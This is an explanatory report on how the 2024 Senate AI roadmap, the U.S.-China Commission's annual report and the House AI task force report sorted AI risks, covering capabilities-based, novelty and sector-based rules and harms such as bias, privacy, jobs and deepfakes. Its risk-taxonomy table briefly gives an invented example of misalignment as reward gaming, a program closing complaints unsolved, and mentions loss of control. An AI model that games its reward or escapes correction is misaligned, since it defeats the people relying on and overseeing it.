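# How US congressional AI reports of 2024 classified AI risks

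## What are the three documents, and what authority did each have?

In 2024 three groups gave the United States Congress written advice on artificial intelligence (AI). On 15 May, four senators published a policy roadmap to set an agenda for bills and spending. On 19 November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000, released its annual report on China. On 17 December, a task force of 24 members of the House of Representatives released a long, field-by-field survey of AI policy. All three groups wrote about dangers from AI, but none set out to write a taxonomy of AI risk, so readers have to infer how each group classified risk, taking into account who wrote each document and for whom.

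### The Senate roadmap

*Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the "Senate roadmap," came from the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic Senate majority leader, led the group with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Most drafting in Congress happens in committees, each with a fixed field such as banking or the armed forces. AI cuts across these fields, and the four senators presented their work as a complement to the committees rather than a replacement for them.

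They began in the summer of 2023 with three briefings for senators, the last of them classified. Nine "AI Insight Forums" followed between September and December. Senators moderated these closed discussions, and more than 150 experts took part. The first forum brought together the chief executives of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, civil rights leaders, and the president of the AFL-CIO, the main US federation of trade unions. Each later forum had a theme, such as the workforce, elections, privacy or national security. The eighth, "Safeguarding Against AI Risks", was the only one with risk in its title.

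The roadmap's eight policy headings repeat the themes of the second to ninth forums, in the same order. The senators had in effect chosen these themes as meeting agendas in 2023, before hearing the experts, which is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the headings.

*US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) gives the roadmap's length as 31 pages. Much of it consists of lists of participants and summaries of the forums. The most prominent number in the policy text is a spending target of at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI innovation, and the senators warned that their proposals were "not an exhaustive menu". Miller and colleagues reported that Schumer had already said he did not intend to wait for one comprehensive plan and expected different committees to turn the roadmap into bills.

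### The Commission's annual report

Congress directed the Commission to focus on how trade and economic ties with China affect the national security of the United States. Its founding statute, in the U.S. Code section *United States-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, requires it to report by 1 December each year and to discuss at least 11 topics. These include China's part in the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the safety of imported food. All the listed topics concern China, and none is AI. The 2024 report covers AI as one of several technologies in which the two countries compete.

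The Commission's *Fact Sheet* explains how the 12 commissioners are chosen. The Senate majority and minority leaders, the Speaker of the House, and the House minority leader choose three each, though the president pro tempore formally appoints the Senate leaders' choices on their recommendation. Each party holds two of these four posts, so the seats split evenly. Commissioners need expertise in national security and US-China relations, serve terms of about two years, and can be reappointed. Robin Cleveland, the chairman in 2024, was a long-serving commissioner. In *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, Cleveland (2024) thanked Senator Mitch McConnell for appointing her in 2009.

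The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission held six public hearings for its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), including one on emerging technologies, and heard 59 expert witnesses. Commissioners also took classified briefings and travelled to Taiwan and Japan. The drafting was more open than the Senate forums had been. The Commission is subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs bodies that advise the federal government, and its *Notice of Open Public Meetings* (2024) invited the public to the sessions where commissioners would edit the drafts.

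All 12 commissioners voted for the report, which has ten chapters and 32 recommendations. They marked ten recommendations as the most important. The first is that Congress fund a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive tasks. That recommendation got much of the technology press's attention, but it is a small part of a report on China. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, counted six recommendations on emerging technology, some of which concern biotechnology or quantum computing.

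### The House report

Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries, a Democrat, appointed the Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence. It had 12 members from each party, drawn from 20 committees, with the Republican Jay Obernolte as chair and the Democrat Ted Lieu as co-chair. Its charge, as quoted in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025), was to detail the regulatory standards and congressional actions that would protect consumers while maintaining investment and innovation.

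The task force's report has 15 chapters and 66 findings. Some chapters cover problems found across the economy, such as data privacy, civil rights or content authenticity (how people can tell what AI has made or altered). Others cover a single industry, such as agriculture, healthcare or finance. One appendix discusses the difficulty of defining AI, and another lists areas for future exploration.

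Published accounts disagree on the length of the House report and its number of recommendations. Kudrin and colleagues gave 273 pages and 85 recommendations, while Iyer and Hendrix (2024), in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*, gave 253 pages and 89. The recommendation counts differ because the House report is inconsistent, with 85 in the covering letter and 89 in the body. The body's count is more reliable because the body contains the recommendations.

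The task force's work ended when it delivered the report in the last weeks of the 118th Congress. Its members intended the report for the next Congress, which began in January 2025, and called it only a first step. Two months after the report's delivery, Kudrin and colleagues doubted whether it would shape legislation at all, because the incoming Trump administration wanted lighter AI regulation.

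### Legal standing

None of the three documents is law, and none bound an agency or a company. Neither chamber of Congress passed any of them. They differ in how close their writers were to the power to legislate.

The Senate roadmap and the House report were written by legislators, who could introduce bills and vote on them, and Schumer controlled much of the Senate's timetable. But four senators out of 100 and 24 representatives out of 435 could not speak for their chambers. Each document reflected agreement between the parties only within a small group. This limited its content as well as its authority, because a proposal that one party's members disliked was unlikely to survive.

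The commissioners were further removed from Congress than a working group inside it. *Congressional Commissions* (2026), a Congressional Research Service guide, describes policy commissions as bodies that study a problem and recommend action but cannot carry out their recommendations. They generally work independently of Congress. The Commission only partly fits the guide's definition, which covers temporary bodies, because it must report every year and its statute sets no end date. The web page for its *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024) calls it a "legislative branch commission", but belonging to that branch does not make its commissioners' opinions those of Congress.

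Press coverage sometimes attributed the Commission's work to Congress. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* credits the AGI proposal to Congress in its headline, although the article correctly names a commission. Congressional leaders choose the commissioners, but they do not approve the text, and neither chamber votes on it. Only the 12 commissioners voted on it, unanimously, in November 2024. Cleveland asked only that Congress welcome, debate and address the recommendations. The trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, in *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations*, described the Commission's stance on China as generally hardline and noted that its recommendations often lead to no action.

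### Two ways to sort a risk

The three documents use different headings and don't provide a common vocabulary for comparing them, so this report uses two sets of categories. The first sorts risks by the kind of danger, and the second by where the harm comes from. The examples in the table are invented.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **By kind of danger** | | |
| Present-day harm | Damage that AI systems already do, or could do with existing abilities | A lender's software turns down good applicants from one neighbourhood |
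| National security threat | A danger to the state from foreign rivals, weapons or attacks, including those that AI makes easier | A foreign intelligence service uses AI to find a way into a city's water system |
| Catastrophic risk | The possibility of mass death or lasting damage to society | A small group uses AI to design and release a virus that kills millions |
| **By source** | | |
| Misuse | People use AI to do damage | A swindler clones a grandson's voice and phones his grandmother for money |
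| Accident | A system fails unintentionally | A hospital program misses a tumour because it has seen few scans of that type |
| Misalignment | A system pursues aims its makers did not intend | A customer-service program, rewarded for closing complaints, closes them unsolved |
| Structural risk | Pressures such as races and concentration of power produce the harm | Two companies each cut safety testing because the other might launch first |

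Accidents and misalignment are easy to confuse. The hospital program does the right task badly, while the customer-service program is good at the wrong task. The difference matters more as systems become more capable, because greater capability tends to reduce accidents but can make misalignment worse. The extreme case is loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system.

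Every risk belongs to both sets. The cloned voice is a present-day harm caused by misuse, and the lender's software is most likely a present-day harm caused by accident. The kinds of danger also overlap. An engineered virus is both a catastrophic risk and a national security threat, since it falls under what officials call CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or materials). Someone who classifies the virus as a national security threat will probably think first of enemies and export controls, while classifying it as a catastrophic risk raises questions about what AI developers should test before release.

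### Reading a classification from a text

Four features of a document show how its authors sorted risks: the headings, the decision rules, the definitions and the verbs.

Headings alone are weak evidence of which risks a report treats as related. The senators took their headings from the forums, and a topic may be under a heading only because it had to go somewhere. The "National Security" section of the Senate roadmap, for example, covers foreign adversaries and bioweapons, but also space debris and the electricity demand of AI systems.

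A decision rule is better evidence, because it shows how a group would deal with a risk it had not listed. The senators asked committees to consider rules based on what an AI system can do, and the House task force asked, among other things, whether a problem was new because of AI. Definitions also matter, because a group will find it hard to propose rules for something it cannot define. The senators noted that experts did not agree on what AGI means and asked committees to define it better. The commissioners defined it themselves and based a recommendation on their definition.

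The roadmap's verbs show how much action the senators wanted. In its list of high-impact uses, they asked committees to "develop legislation" on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, "consider legislation" on other harms to children online, and "explore mechanisms" against fraud targeting the elderly. They recognised all three as harms, but they were ready for a bill on the first, open to one on the second, and still looking for a method on the third. Statements that use "recognizes" or "acknowledges" are weaker still, because they include no request for action.

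Readers need to take the exact verb of each request from the roadmap itself, because a summary can obscure it. Miller and colleagues sorted the requests into funding, new legislation and further study, which is sensible for a news summary. But their list of new legislation includes several items that committees need only "consider", and their list for further study includes a request to "develop legislation" on the data that financial firms use in AI models.

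Verbs are also safer to compare within a document than between documents. The senators were addressing colleagues who protect their own committees' authority, and politeness alone would explain much of their "encourages the relevant committees to consider". The commissioners address Congress directly, as their statute provides, and risk little by being bold. Their "establish and fund" on AGI is more meaningful because they chose not to write that way about everything. In two of the other nine key recommendations, on tax breaks for investment in certain Chinese companies and on Chinese involvement in biotechnology, they ask Congress only to "consider legislation".

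The commissioners had no mandate to examine an American bank's lending software, so its absence from their report is no evidence that they thought it harmless. The House task force had a chapter each on civil rights and financial services, so a limited mandate would not explain an omission in either area.

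## What rule did each document use to sort AI risks?

The three groups would have asked different questions about an AI problem they had not already listed. The senators would have asked mainly what the system could do. The House task force would have asked whether AI had made the problem new and which agency already handled similar problems. The commissioners would have asked how the United States compared with China. Only the task force stated its questions as general principles. The senators' rule comes from a single section of the roadmap, and the Commission's is inferred from how it organised its technology chapter.

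### The eight Senate headings

The roadmap's eight headings follow no single principle. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) said they "mirror the topics of the forums". The senators did not explain the grouping, so the right-hand column is inferred from the requests under each heading.

| Heading | What the requests under it have in common |
|---|---|
| Supporting U.S. Innovation in AI | A goal: more research, money and computing resources |
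| AI and the Workforce | The people affected |
| High Impact Uses of AI | The setting in which someone uses AI, such as housing or health care |
| Elections and Democracy | The institution at risk |
| Privacy and Liability | Legal questions: who may hold personal data, and who answers for harm |
| Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, and Copyright | What outsiders may know about a system, and who owns the material involved |
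| Safeguarding Against AI Risks | What a system is able to do |
| National Security | The agencies and foreign rivals involved |

Because the headings follow so many principles, one risk can belong under several of them. Synthetic media (images, sound or video that AI has made or altered) comes up under elections because of false campaign material, under high-impact uses because of sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent, and under transparency, where the senators discuss ways of recording where a file came from. A committee could not use the headings to decide where a new risk belongs or how seriously to take it. The closest thing to a rule for that is under the seventh heading, "Safeguarding Against AI Risks".

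### The capabilities-based regime

The senators' first request in that section is to companies rather than to Congress. They encourage developers to test their systems in detail and not to release any that "cannot meet industry standards". On its own, this request would let companies set their own standards.

Experts at the forums had proposed "risk regimes", meaning rules for deciding which AI systems need more scrutiny. One proposal was to sort systems by technical size, which could be measured by the amount of computation behind a model or by the number of its parameters, the internal numbers that determine how it processes information. Another was to sort them by use case, so that a program for choosing tenants would face different rules from one that recommends films. The Senate AI Working Group favoured a regime that "focuses on the capabilities of AI systems", but it only asked committees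 to consider one.

The senators did not say why they passed over the other proposals, but both have known weaknesses. Size is appealing because a company can count it, but it is an unreliable guide to ability. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the AI chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's annual report, gives an example in a footnote. WuDao 2.0, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released in 2021, had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3. The researchers Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued that this did not make it the better system unless its data and computing power had grown to match.

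Classifying risks by use is difficult for general-purpose models, which have no single use when they are released. The same chatbot can draft a wedding speech, summarise a patient's notes and write computer code, and its developer may not know in advance how each customer will use it.

A rule based on capabilities avoids both problems, because it would cover a small model that turned out to be dangerous and exempt a large one that did not. It should also stay relevant as the technology changes, since a rule about models that can help someone make a nerve agent applies however engineers build the next generation. To keep the regime adaptable, the senators asked that it follow the latest research on AI capabilities and allow for regular updates.

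A model's abilities are hard to measure because nobody can determine them from its design. Testers have to try things, and a model may fail a test because they asked in the wrong way. Lawmakers would also have to set a threshold for how much ability is too much. Chemistry textbooks also help people make poisons, so the threshold would have to specify how much more help a model must give, and to whom, before the rules apply.

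The senators knew that measurement was the weak point, and several of their requests are for better testing. These include red-teaming (in which testers attack a system to find its faults), commercial auditing standards, and bug bounties, which are payments to people who report flaws. They also asked committees to "explore proxy metrics" until tests can measure capabilities directly.

The senators did not name a proxy, but the most likely candidates are computation and parameter counts, the technical measures they had just mentioned. If so, the first working version of a capabilities-based regime would sort models by size. The capabilities language would still matter, because the proxy could be replaced once a better measure exists, whereas a law that treats size itself as the danger gives no reason to change the measure.

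The senators also wanted the regime to protect proprietary information. This conflicts with good measurement, because outside testers usually learn more about a system when the company lets them see more of it. The roadmap has no suggestion for resolving this conflict.

### Short, medium and long term

The senators wrote that the regime should also take into account "short-, medium-, and long-term risks", but they did not date these periods or assign any risks to them. Elsewhere in the roadmap, they connected the "long-term future of work" with increasingly capable general-purpose systems that might displace workers, and they wanted intelligence agencies to continue "long-term monitoring" of rivals' technology, including AGI. Judging from these two passages, they seem to have used "long-term" mostly for risks from systems more capable than those of 2024.

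The three periods are not three categories of risk. A committee could not use them to decide whether job losses are a medium-term or a long-term problem, or whether a distant danger deserves more attention than a present one. The senators did make clear that a regime designed only for existing harms would be too narrow. In the same passage, they noted that models and methods of testing them would improve, and that better ways of managing risk might emerge.

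### When must a company test before release?

A capabilities-based regime needs a rule for when developers must test a model before release. If testing is optional, a dangerous capability may be discovered only after the public has access to the model. The senators left this rule to committees, asking them to develop "an analytical framework" specifying the circumstances that would justify a requirement. That leaves open which models the requirement would cover, who would test them, and whether anyone could stop a release after a bad result.

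The Senate roadmap is firmer about AI systems that the government buys. Its section on high-impact uses says the federal government "must ensure appropriate testing and evaluation" of these systems. The two parties probably found this easier to agree on because a buyer can set conditions without a new law on private companies.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Senate AI Working Group's Roadmap Leaves Many Questions Unanswered* described the roadmap as a step forward that also exposed "profound uncertainty and lack of consensus" about how to govern AI. The criticism fits the capabilities-based regime well, because the senators chose a direction but left committees to choose the threshold, the tests and the means of enforcement. Some of this vagueness was deliberate, since the senators had always planned to leave legislation to the committees, but the section still gave those committees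 little text they could use in a bill.

### Sorting by use at the same time

The senators favoured capabilities over use cases, but the roadmap's longest list of specific harms is under "High Impact Uses of AI", where they sort by use. They start from the principle that existing law, including consumer protection and civil rights law, must apply to AI systems. They say committees should look for gaps in how that law applies and write new legislative language to fill any they find. If necessary, regulators could then impose "case-by-case requirements on high-risk uses", such as testing or transparency.

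In this section, the senators sorted risks by the decision that AI affects. They were concerned about "black box" systems, whose workings outsiders cannot follow. They wrote that opacity may be unacceptable where US law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system operates, but they did not call for a ban on all such systems. Opacity matters little in a film recommender, but a lender has to be able to tell a rejected applicant why it refused the loan. The senators also asked committees to consider banning social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens' behaviour. A social scoring system might need only simple software, so a test of capabilities could easily miss it.

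The two schemes therefore cover different cases. Sorting by use covers a simple program that ranks tenants, which can keep a family out of a flat even though it may have no advanced abilities. Sorting by capability also covers a very capable model that is still in a laboratory, since someone could steal it before it is put to use. Congress would have good reason to keep both schemes if it were worried about both risks.

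The roadmap doesn't explain how they fit together. Its only link between them is a request that any transparency rules "align with any potential risk regime". Suppose a hospital uses a highly capable general-purpose model to draft appointment letters. The capabilities-based regime might subject the model to strict testing, while a rule based on use would probably leave the hospital alone. The roadmap doesn't specify whether the developer, the hospital or both would have duties.

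### The House: is the problem new?

The House task force started from existing law. Its novelty test sorts AI issues into new issues, issues that AI has significantly changed, and old issues that AI has left largely unchanged.

Three hypothetical cases show the difference. A bookkeeper who uses a chatbot to write false invoices commits ordinary fraud, and prosecutors can charge her without an AI law. A teenager who uses AI to make a nude image of a classmate commits an old kind of harassment, but he no longer needs a real nude photograph or any skill, so laws that assume a real photograph may not cover him. The question of whether a machine can be the inventor on a patent is closer to new, because it hardly arose before machines could produce plausible inventions.

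Depending on the case, the sensible response is to enforce the existing law, repair it, or consider a new one. The test has a practical advantage over the Senate's rule because a committee's lawyers can start applying it immediately by reading the statutes, without waiting for a science of measuring AI capabilities. It also guards against passing a second law on something already illegal.

But the test doesn't measure how bad a problem is, and a new problem can be trivial. Biological weapons can kill a great many people, but they existed long before AI, so the danger that AI might help someone make one would count as an old issue that AI has changed, in the same category as the teenager's fake image. Congress can use the test to find where the law may have gaps, but it would need some other way to decide which gap to fill first.

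The middle category is also hard to define. If AI lets a fraudster send 10,000 convincing letters instead of ten, each letter is the same crime as before, but the police have a much larger workload. Reasonable people could disagree about whether AI has changed the issue, and many of the most contested questions are likely to be like this. The answer can also change as systems improve, so Congress would have to repeat the test.

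The task force also spoke of protecting people from "accidental and malicious uses" of AI. These roughly match accident and misuse, two of the four sources of harm. Both describe something a person does with AI, so misalignment fits less well, although on a broad reading it could count as an accident.

### The House: which agency is already in charge?

The task force's other main rule was sector-based regulation, in which the agency that already regulates a field also regulates AI in that field. The law firm DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024) presents this rule as the centre of the House report. The Fox News article *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action* (Elkind, 2024) quotes the task force's call for "a flexible sectoral regulatory framework" and links it to light-touch regulation.

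Under this approach, the Food and Drug Administration would judge AI in medical devices, and banking regulators would judge AI in lending. These agencies already have legal powers, inspectors and experience with the companies they supervise. They also know how AI is used in their fields. A medical regulator is better able than a general AI office to recognize that an error rate tolerable in a program that sorts X-rays by urgency may be unacceptable in one that decides which patients never see a doctor. Companies also gain some legal clarity because they keep dealing with a regulator they know.

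General-purpose models are hard to assign to one regulator, just as they are hard to classify by use, because they are used in many fields. A model that hospitals, banks and schools all use has several regulators, each of which sees only its own part, so a fault in the model itself may be no regulator's responsibility. Agencies also differ in how much they know about AI, so one might find a fault quickly while another finds the same fault slowly.

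The House report similarly organizes its chapters by industry and economy-wide concern, rather than by type of risk, such as misuse, accidents or loss of control. The task force's views on misuse are therefore spread across several chapters.

This arrangement let a member of a financial services committee, for example, go straight to the relevant chapter. It probably also made agreement easier, since members could settle on a recommendation about farms or banks without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is in general. The cross-cutting chapters cover some of the risks that don't belong to a single industry. But a risk that fits neither an industry nor one of the task force's chosen themes has no obvious place in such a report.

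Finally, the task force recommended that Congress proceed in increments, because it was unreasonable to expect Congress to pass a definitive AI law that year. The headline of Elkind's article overstates this as a case for not acting at all. Small steps let lawmakers correct their mistakes, which is valuable when the technology changes quickly. The approach works best when harms also arrive in small steps, so that each one gives warning of the next. It offers less protection against a harm that is very large the first time it happens.

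### The Commission: which country is ahead?

The commission's chapter sorts risks first by technology, covering AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and advanced batteries. For each, it examines what the technology means for trade and national security, how the two countries' abilities compare, what the Chinese government is spending, and how China's armed forces might use the results. Overall, it found the two countries "neck-and-neck", with the leader depending on the technology.

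The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission then split AI into parts and compared the countries again. Its judgements and figures below date from 2024 or earlier.

| Part of AI | Who was ahead | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | The United States and its partners | Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips |
| Computing power and cloud services | The United States | Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 67 percent of the world cloud market, and China's three largest providers about 8 percent |
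| AI models | The United States | Industry insiders put Chinese firms at least a year behind, and Alibaba's chairman said at least two |
| Data | Neither clearly | China had more data on user behaviour and from public surveillance, while US data were better in quality and more diverse |

The chapter can be read as defining a risk as a gap between the United States and China, though the commissioners never wrote this. They warned in the opening paragraph that whichever country secures a lead in key technologies "will tip the balance of power in its favor". Where the United States was ahead, the danger was that China would catch up, for instance by renting advanced chips through foreign cloud services when it could not buy them. In batteries, where China was ahead, the commissioners worried about American dependence on Chinese suppliers. China had 77 percent of the world's battery production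 capacity in 2022, and the United States had 6 percent.

The chapter's recommendations follow the same pattern: they would either build up American technology, as with AGI and quantum computing, or limit Chinese access and influence, for example by restricting imports of advanced humanoid robots that Chinese entities control. That proposal would not cover an identical robot from an American factory. None of the recommendations includes testing American AI systems before release. Commissioner Michael Kuiken argued in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover" on AGI.

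The treatment of open models, which anyone can download and build on, shows how much the sorting rule matters. The senators put the choice between open and closed models under "Safeguarding Against AI Risks", for committees to investigate. The commissioners summarised the general debate, including arguments about safety and abuse, then said the "one key distinction" for competition with China was that open models give Chinese companies access to American technology.

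The commissioners read China's own AI rules in the same way. Chinese regulators required companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether a model gives "safe" answers, and to submit another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would refuse to answer. Roughly half of these concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The commissioners treated the requirements mainly as something that could make Chinese models worse. That is a fair judgement, given how much of the testing was political censorship, but they did not consider whether any of the testing might also make a model safer.

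In the chapter, the commissioners used international talks on AI safety as evidence about China's behaviour. They noted that China attended the British AI Safety Summit in 2023 and met American officials in Geneva in May 2024, but called this "surface-level engagement" and contrasted it with China's reluctance to accept limits on military AI. They did not discuss which safety problems the talks were meant to solve.

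One passage does not fit the rule. The commissioners reported that experts in both countries feared AI could speed up a military crisis by encouraging hasty decisions. That danger doesn't depend on which side has the better system, so narrowing the gap would not remove it.

Sorting risks by which country leads has the advantage of producing numbers, but the result can depend on which number is used. China had published 575,258 AI research articles to America's 359,415, while American papers had received about 13.3 million citations to China's 8.8 million. The commissioners acknowledged that the comparison of research depended on the metric, and considered citations a better guide than volume. The method also adapts easily to new technologies, since one country can always be compared with another. But it is a poor guide to safety, because an American company's release of a dangerous model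 might extend the US lead on every measure in the table.

### One phone call under three rules

Suppose a scammer finds a video of a young man online and uses AI to copy his voice. The scammer then phones the young man's grandmother, pretends to be him, and says he is in jail and needs money by tonight. She sends it.

The senators covered parts of this call in three sections of the roadmap. Under high-impact uses, they asked committees to explore ways to deter AI fraud against vulnerable people such as the elderly. Under liability, they asked whether the law needs clearer standards for holding developers, deployers and users responsible for harm. Under transparency and intellectual property, they asked committees to consider protecting people against unauthorised use of their voice, and said such a law should take fraud victims, among others, into account. The grandson and the grandmother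 might therefore both have claims under different laws.

The effect of the capabilities-based regime is less clear, and the rest of this example is inference. A rule based on size would probably miss the program, because copying a voice takes a far smaller model than those behind the largest chatbots. A capability test would find it by measuring how convincing the copy is and how short a recording the program needs. But the test would also flag a program that restores the voice of someone who lost it to throat cancer, since both programs can do the same thing. To tell them apart, regulators would have to look at safeguards as well, such as whether the company checks that the owner of the voice has agreed. Because the senators left open when testing must come before release, the company might be free to sell the program without any test.

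Under the House's novelty test, the call is most likely an old problem that AI has changed. Scammers have long pretended to be relatives in trouble, and the law already treats this as fraud, but the grandmother can no longer rely on recognising her grandson's voice. The call is plainly a malicious use, and it meets the task force's preference for acting on demonstrable harm.

Sector-based regulation would then divide responsibility for the call among agencies. The Federal Communications Commission regulates telephone services, the Federal Trade Commission pursues consumer fraud, and banking regulators supervise the bank that sent the money. All of them have experience with scams. But the company that made the voice program is neither a bank nor a telephone company, so whether anyone regulates it would depend on the scope of the Federal Trade Commission's general powers. The House report's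 chapter on content authenticity is the natural place to look for an answer.

The Commission would not count the call as described as a risk, because an American swindler robbing an American grandmother has nothing to do with China and so fell outside its mandate. A footnote to its chapter does describe a suspected voice clone. In January 2024, on the day of Taiwan's presidential election, a group that Microsoft tracks as Storm-1376 posted audio clips that Microsoft suspected were AI-generated. In them, Terry Gou, the owner of the electronics company Foxconn, appeared to endorse a presidential candidate, though he had formally endorsed nobody. The Commission included the case because it linked the group to China's security services. If such a group had copied the grandson's voice to trick a relative with access to military secrets, the call would have belonged in the Commission's report too.

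## Which present-day harms did each document recognise?

The senators and the House task force recognised most of the same present-day harms from AI, including discrimination, loss of privacy, fake sexual images, fraud, and bad decisions in medicine and finance. They differed in how plainly they described each harm and whether they wanted a new law against it. The Commission said almost nothing about these harms.

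### Discrimination and civil rights

The two groups of legislators differed most on bias. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group acknowledged that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact". Disparate impact is a legal term for a procedure that formally treats everyone alike but disadvantages one group more. For example, if a program that screens job applications passes 30 of every 100 men but only 20 of every 100 women, women pass at two-thirds of the men's rate. Since 1978, federal guidelines for employers have treated a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign, even if nobody told the program to consider sex.

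The senators attributed the worry to other people by writing "some have concerns", and avoided saying whether they shared it. But in the roadmap's national security section, they wrote in their own voice that AI "has the potential to increase the risk posed by bioweapons".

The Senate roadmap was probably cautious on bias because it had to satisfy two senators from each party, and Republicans and Democrats disagree about whether unequal results should count as discrimination when nobody intended them. A lack of evidence is a less likely reason, since the forum on high-impact uses included Lisa Rice, who heads the National Fair Housing Alliance; Cathy O'Neil, whose firm audits algorithms; and Hoan Ton-That, whose company, Clearview AI, sells facial recognition to police forces.

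The senators were similarly cautious in asking any committee working on AI to explore how it may affect parts of the population differently, "both positively and negatively". They set one firmer limit, that uses of AI should not "directly or inadvertently" infringe constitutional rights or break existing antidiscrimination laws. They also wanted regulators to be able to get the information they need to enforce those laws. That access would matter because a rejected tenant sees only her own rejection, and finding a pattern of discrimination requires seeing the software's other decisions.

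The House task force gave civil rights a chapter. Its central claim, quoted in The Hill's *House task force releases sweeping end-of-year report on AI*, is that acting on flawed outputs "can deprive Americans of constitutional rights". In this account, someone loses something the law protects because an official or a company acts on a wrong or misleading AI output. The task force also described how businesses, government and the police had already used AI in ways that contributed to discrimination, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lawyers Committee Recognizes House Taskforce AI Report Recommendations*.

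The task force's main remedy was to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person actively looks for flaws when AI contributes to a high-stakes decision. If facial recognition software wrongly matches a man to a robbery, a detective who checks where he was that night can catch the error before he is arrested. The check helps much less if the detective trusts the software and looks only for evidence that confirms the match.

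LDF (2024), a civil rights law organisation that began as the legal arm of the NAACP, noted the task force's acknowledgement that AI can worsen existing biases "even when it is accurate". For example, a hospital might offer extra care to the patients who a program predicts will cost the most. If poorer patients cost less because they have trouble getting appointments, the program can direct the extra care to richer patients even though it predicts everyone's costs correctly. Checking the predictions for errors would not reveal the problem.

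A human reviewer also sees one case at a time and so can't detect disparate impact, which shows up only in statistics on the whole system. The task force's other requests in this area, for technical standards and for regulators with the right tools, may therefore matter more than human review.

### Privacy

The senators went further than the task force on privacy. They supported "a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" and listed issues it should address, none of them specific to AI: data minimisation (collecting no more than a task needs), data security, consumers' rights over their data, consent and disclosure, and data brokers (companies that trade in personal information). Federal law already protected some data, such as medical records, but the United States had no general privacy statute.

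In a separate, weaker request about AI, they ask committees to "explore policy mechanisms" to reduce the amount of non-public personal information that AI systems store or use, including incentives for research on privacy-enhancing technologies. One such technology lets hospitals train a shared model while each keeps its patients' records on its own computers. Limiting personal information before training is important because a trained model has no separate file on each person that an engineer could delete.

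The roadmap's health care requests, by contrast, called for the National Institutes of Health and other agencies to make more medical data available for machine learning, while "carefully addressing the privacy issues". More data could produce better diagnostic programs, especially for patients whom older data sets left out, but every new data set can also leak. The senators did not say how to weigh the medical benefits against the privacy risk.

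The House task force stated more directly that AI could make privacy harms worse, and found that Americans had limited recourse for many of them. It did not ask Congress for a comprehensive privacy law, but recommended that privacy laws be general and technology-neutral, and that Congress look for ways to give researchers and companies access to data while protecting people's privacy.

A technology-neutral law would treat the sale of someone's location history the same way whether a clerk or an AI model analysed it. Such a law stays relevant as technology changes and leaves fewer loopholes, but it could fail to address AI's unusual ability to infer facts that nobody disclosed. For example, a shop's model might guess from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant, and a law about the data she handed over may not cover that guess.

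The Lawyers' Committee linked privacy to discrimination, a connection that the chapter divisions of both documents tend to obscure. In its statement on the House report, it blamed "rampant data collection" as well as AI for creating and worsening discrimination. A company needs detailed data about people before its software can sort them unfairly, so a privacy law would also help prevent discrimination.

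### Jobs

The roadmap's introduction lists changes to the workforce first among the risks that brought the senators together. The senators reported "wide agreement" at the forums that workers, from blue-collar staff to senior executives, were worried about their jobs. They repeatedly used the word "displacement" and asked for a policy framework that would include ways to "combat disruptive workforce displacement".

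The task force covered jobs and schooling in one chapter, where it mostly recommended building skills through science and technology teaching, AI literacy (knowing what AI can do and how to use it), and training for more AI specialists. It also wanted Congress to monitor how labour laws and worker protections interact with AI. On this account, the main danger is that Americans will not know enough to use AI or to fill the jobs it creates.

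These are different economic problems. If a law firm can't find a paralegal who knows how to use AI, a training course helps both the firm and the paralegal. If one paralegal with AI can do the work of five, training all five does not create four more jobs. The other four may find work elsewhere, as many displaced workers have, but that depends on what other employers need.

The senators recognised the second problem more clearly than the House did, although most of their remedies suit the first. They encouraged legislation on training and "upskilling", with incentives for employers to fit retrained staff into new workplaces and for employees to take courses at community colleges and universities. They also wanted developers and employers to consult unions and other workers' representatives while building and introducing AI. They did not propose any measures, such as longer unemployment benefits,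 for workers whom retraining does not help.

The senators' most useful idea may have been to measure job displacement. They were "encouraged by" the Workforce Data for Analyzing and Tracking Automation Act, a bill under which the Bureau of Labor Statistics would record how many jobs automation removes, how many it creates, and which skills employers want. Those figures would help Congress tell which of the two problems it has.

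### Fake images, children and fraud

The senators made their firmest request for new law on child sexual abuse images. For non-consensual intimate images of adults and "other harmful deepfakes" (convincing fakes of real people), they supported only "consideration of legislation".

For other online harms to children, the senators suggested that companies take "reasonable steps to consider such risks in product design and operation". Under that wording, companies would have to consider the risks but not prevent them. A company that added a chatbot to a children's game could comply by studying whether the bot might encourage self-harm and keeping a record, even if the study missed something. The senators were also worried by data on social media and mental health, but on that issue they asked agencies for further study and action.

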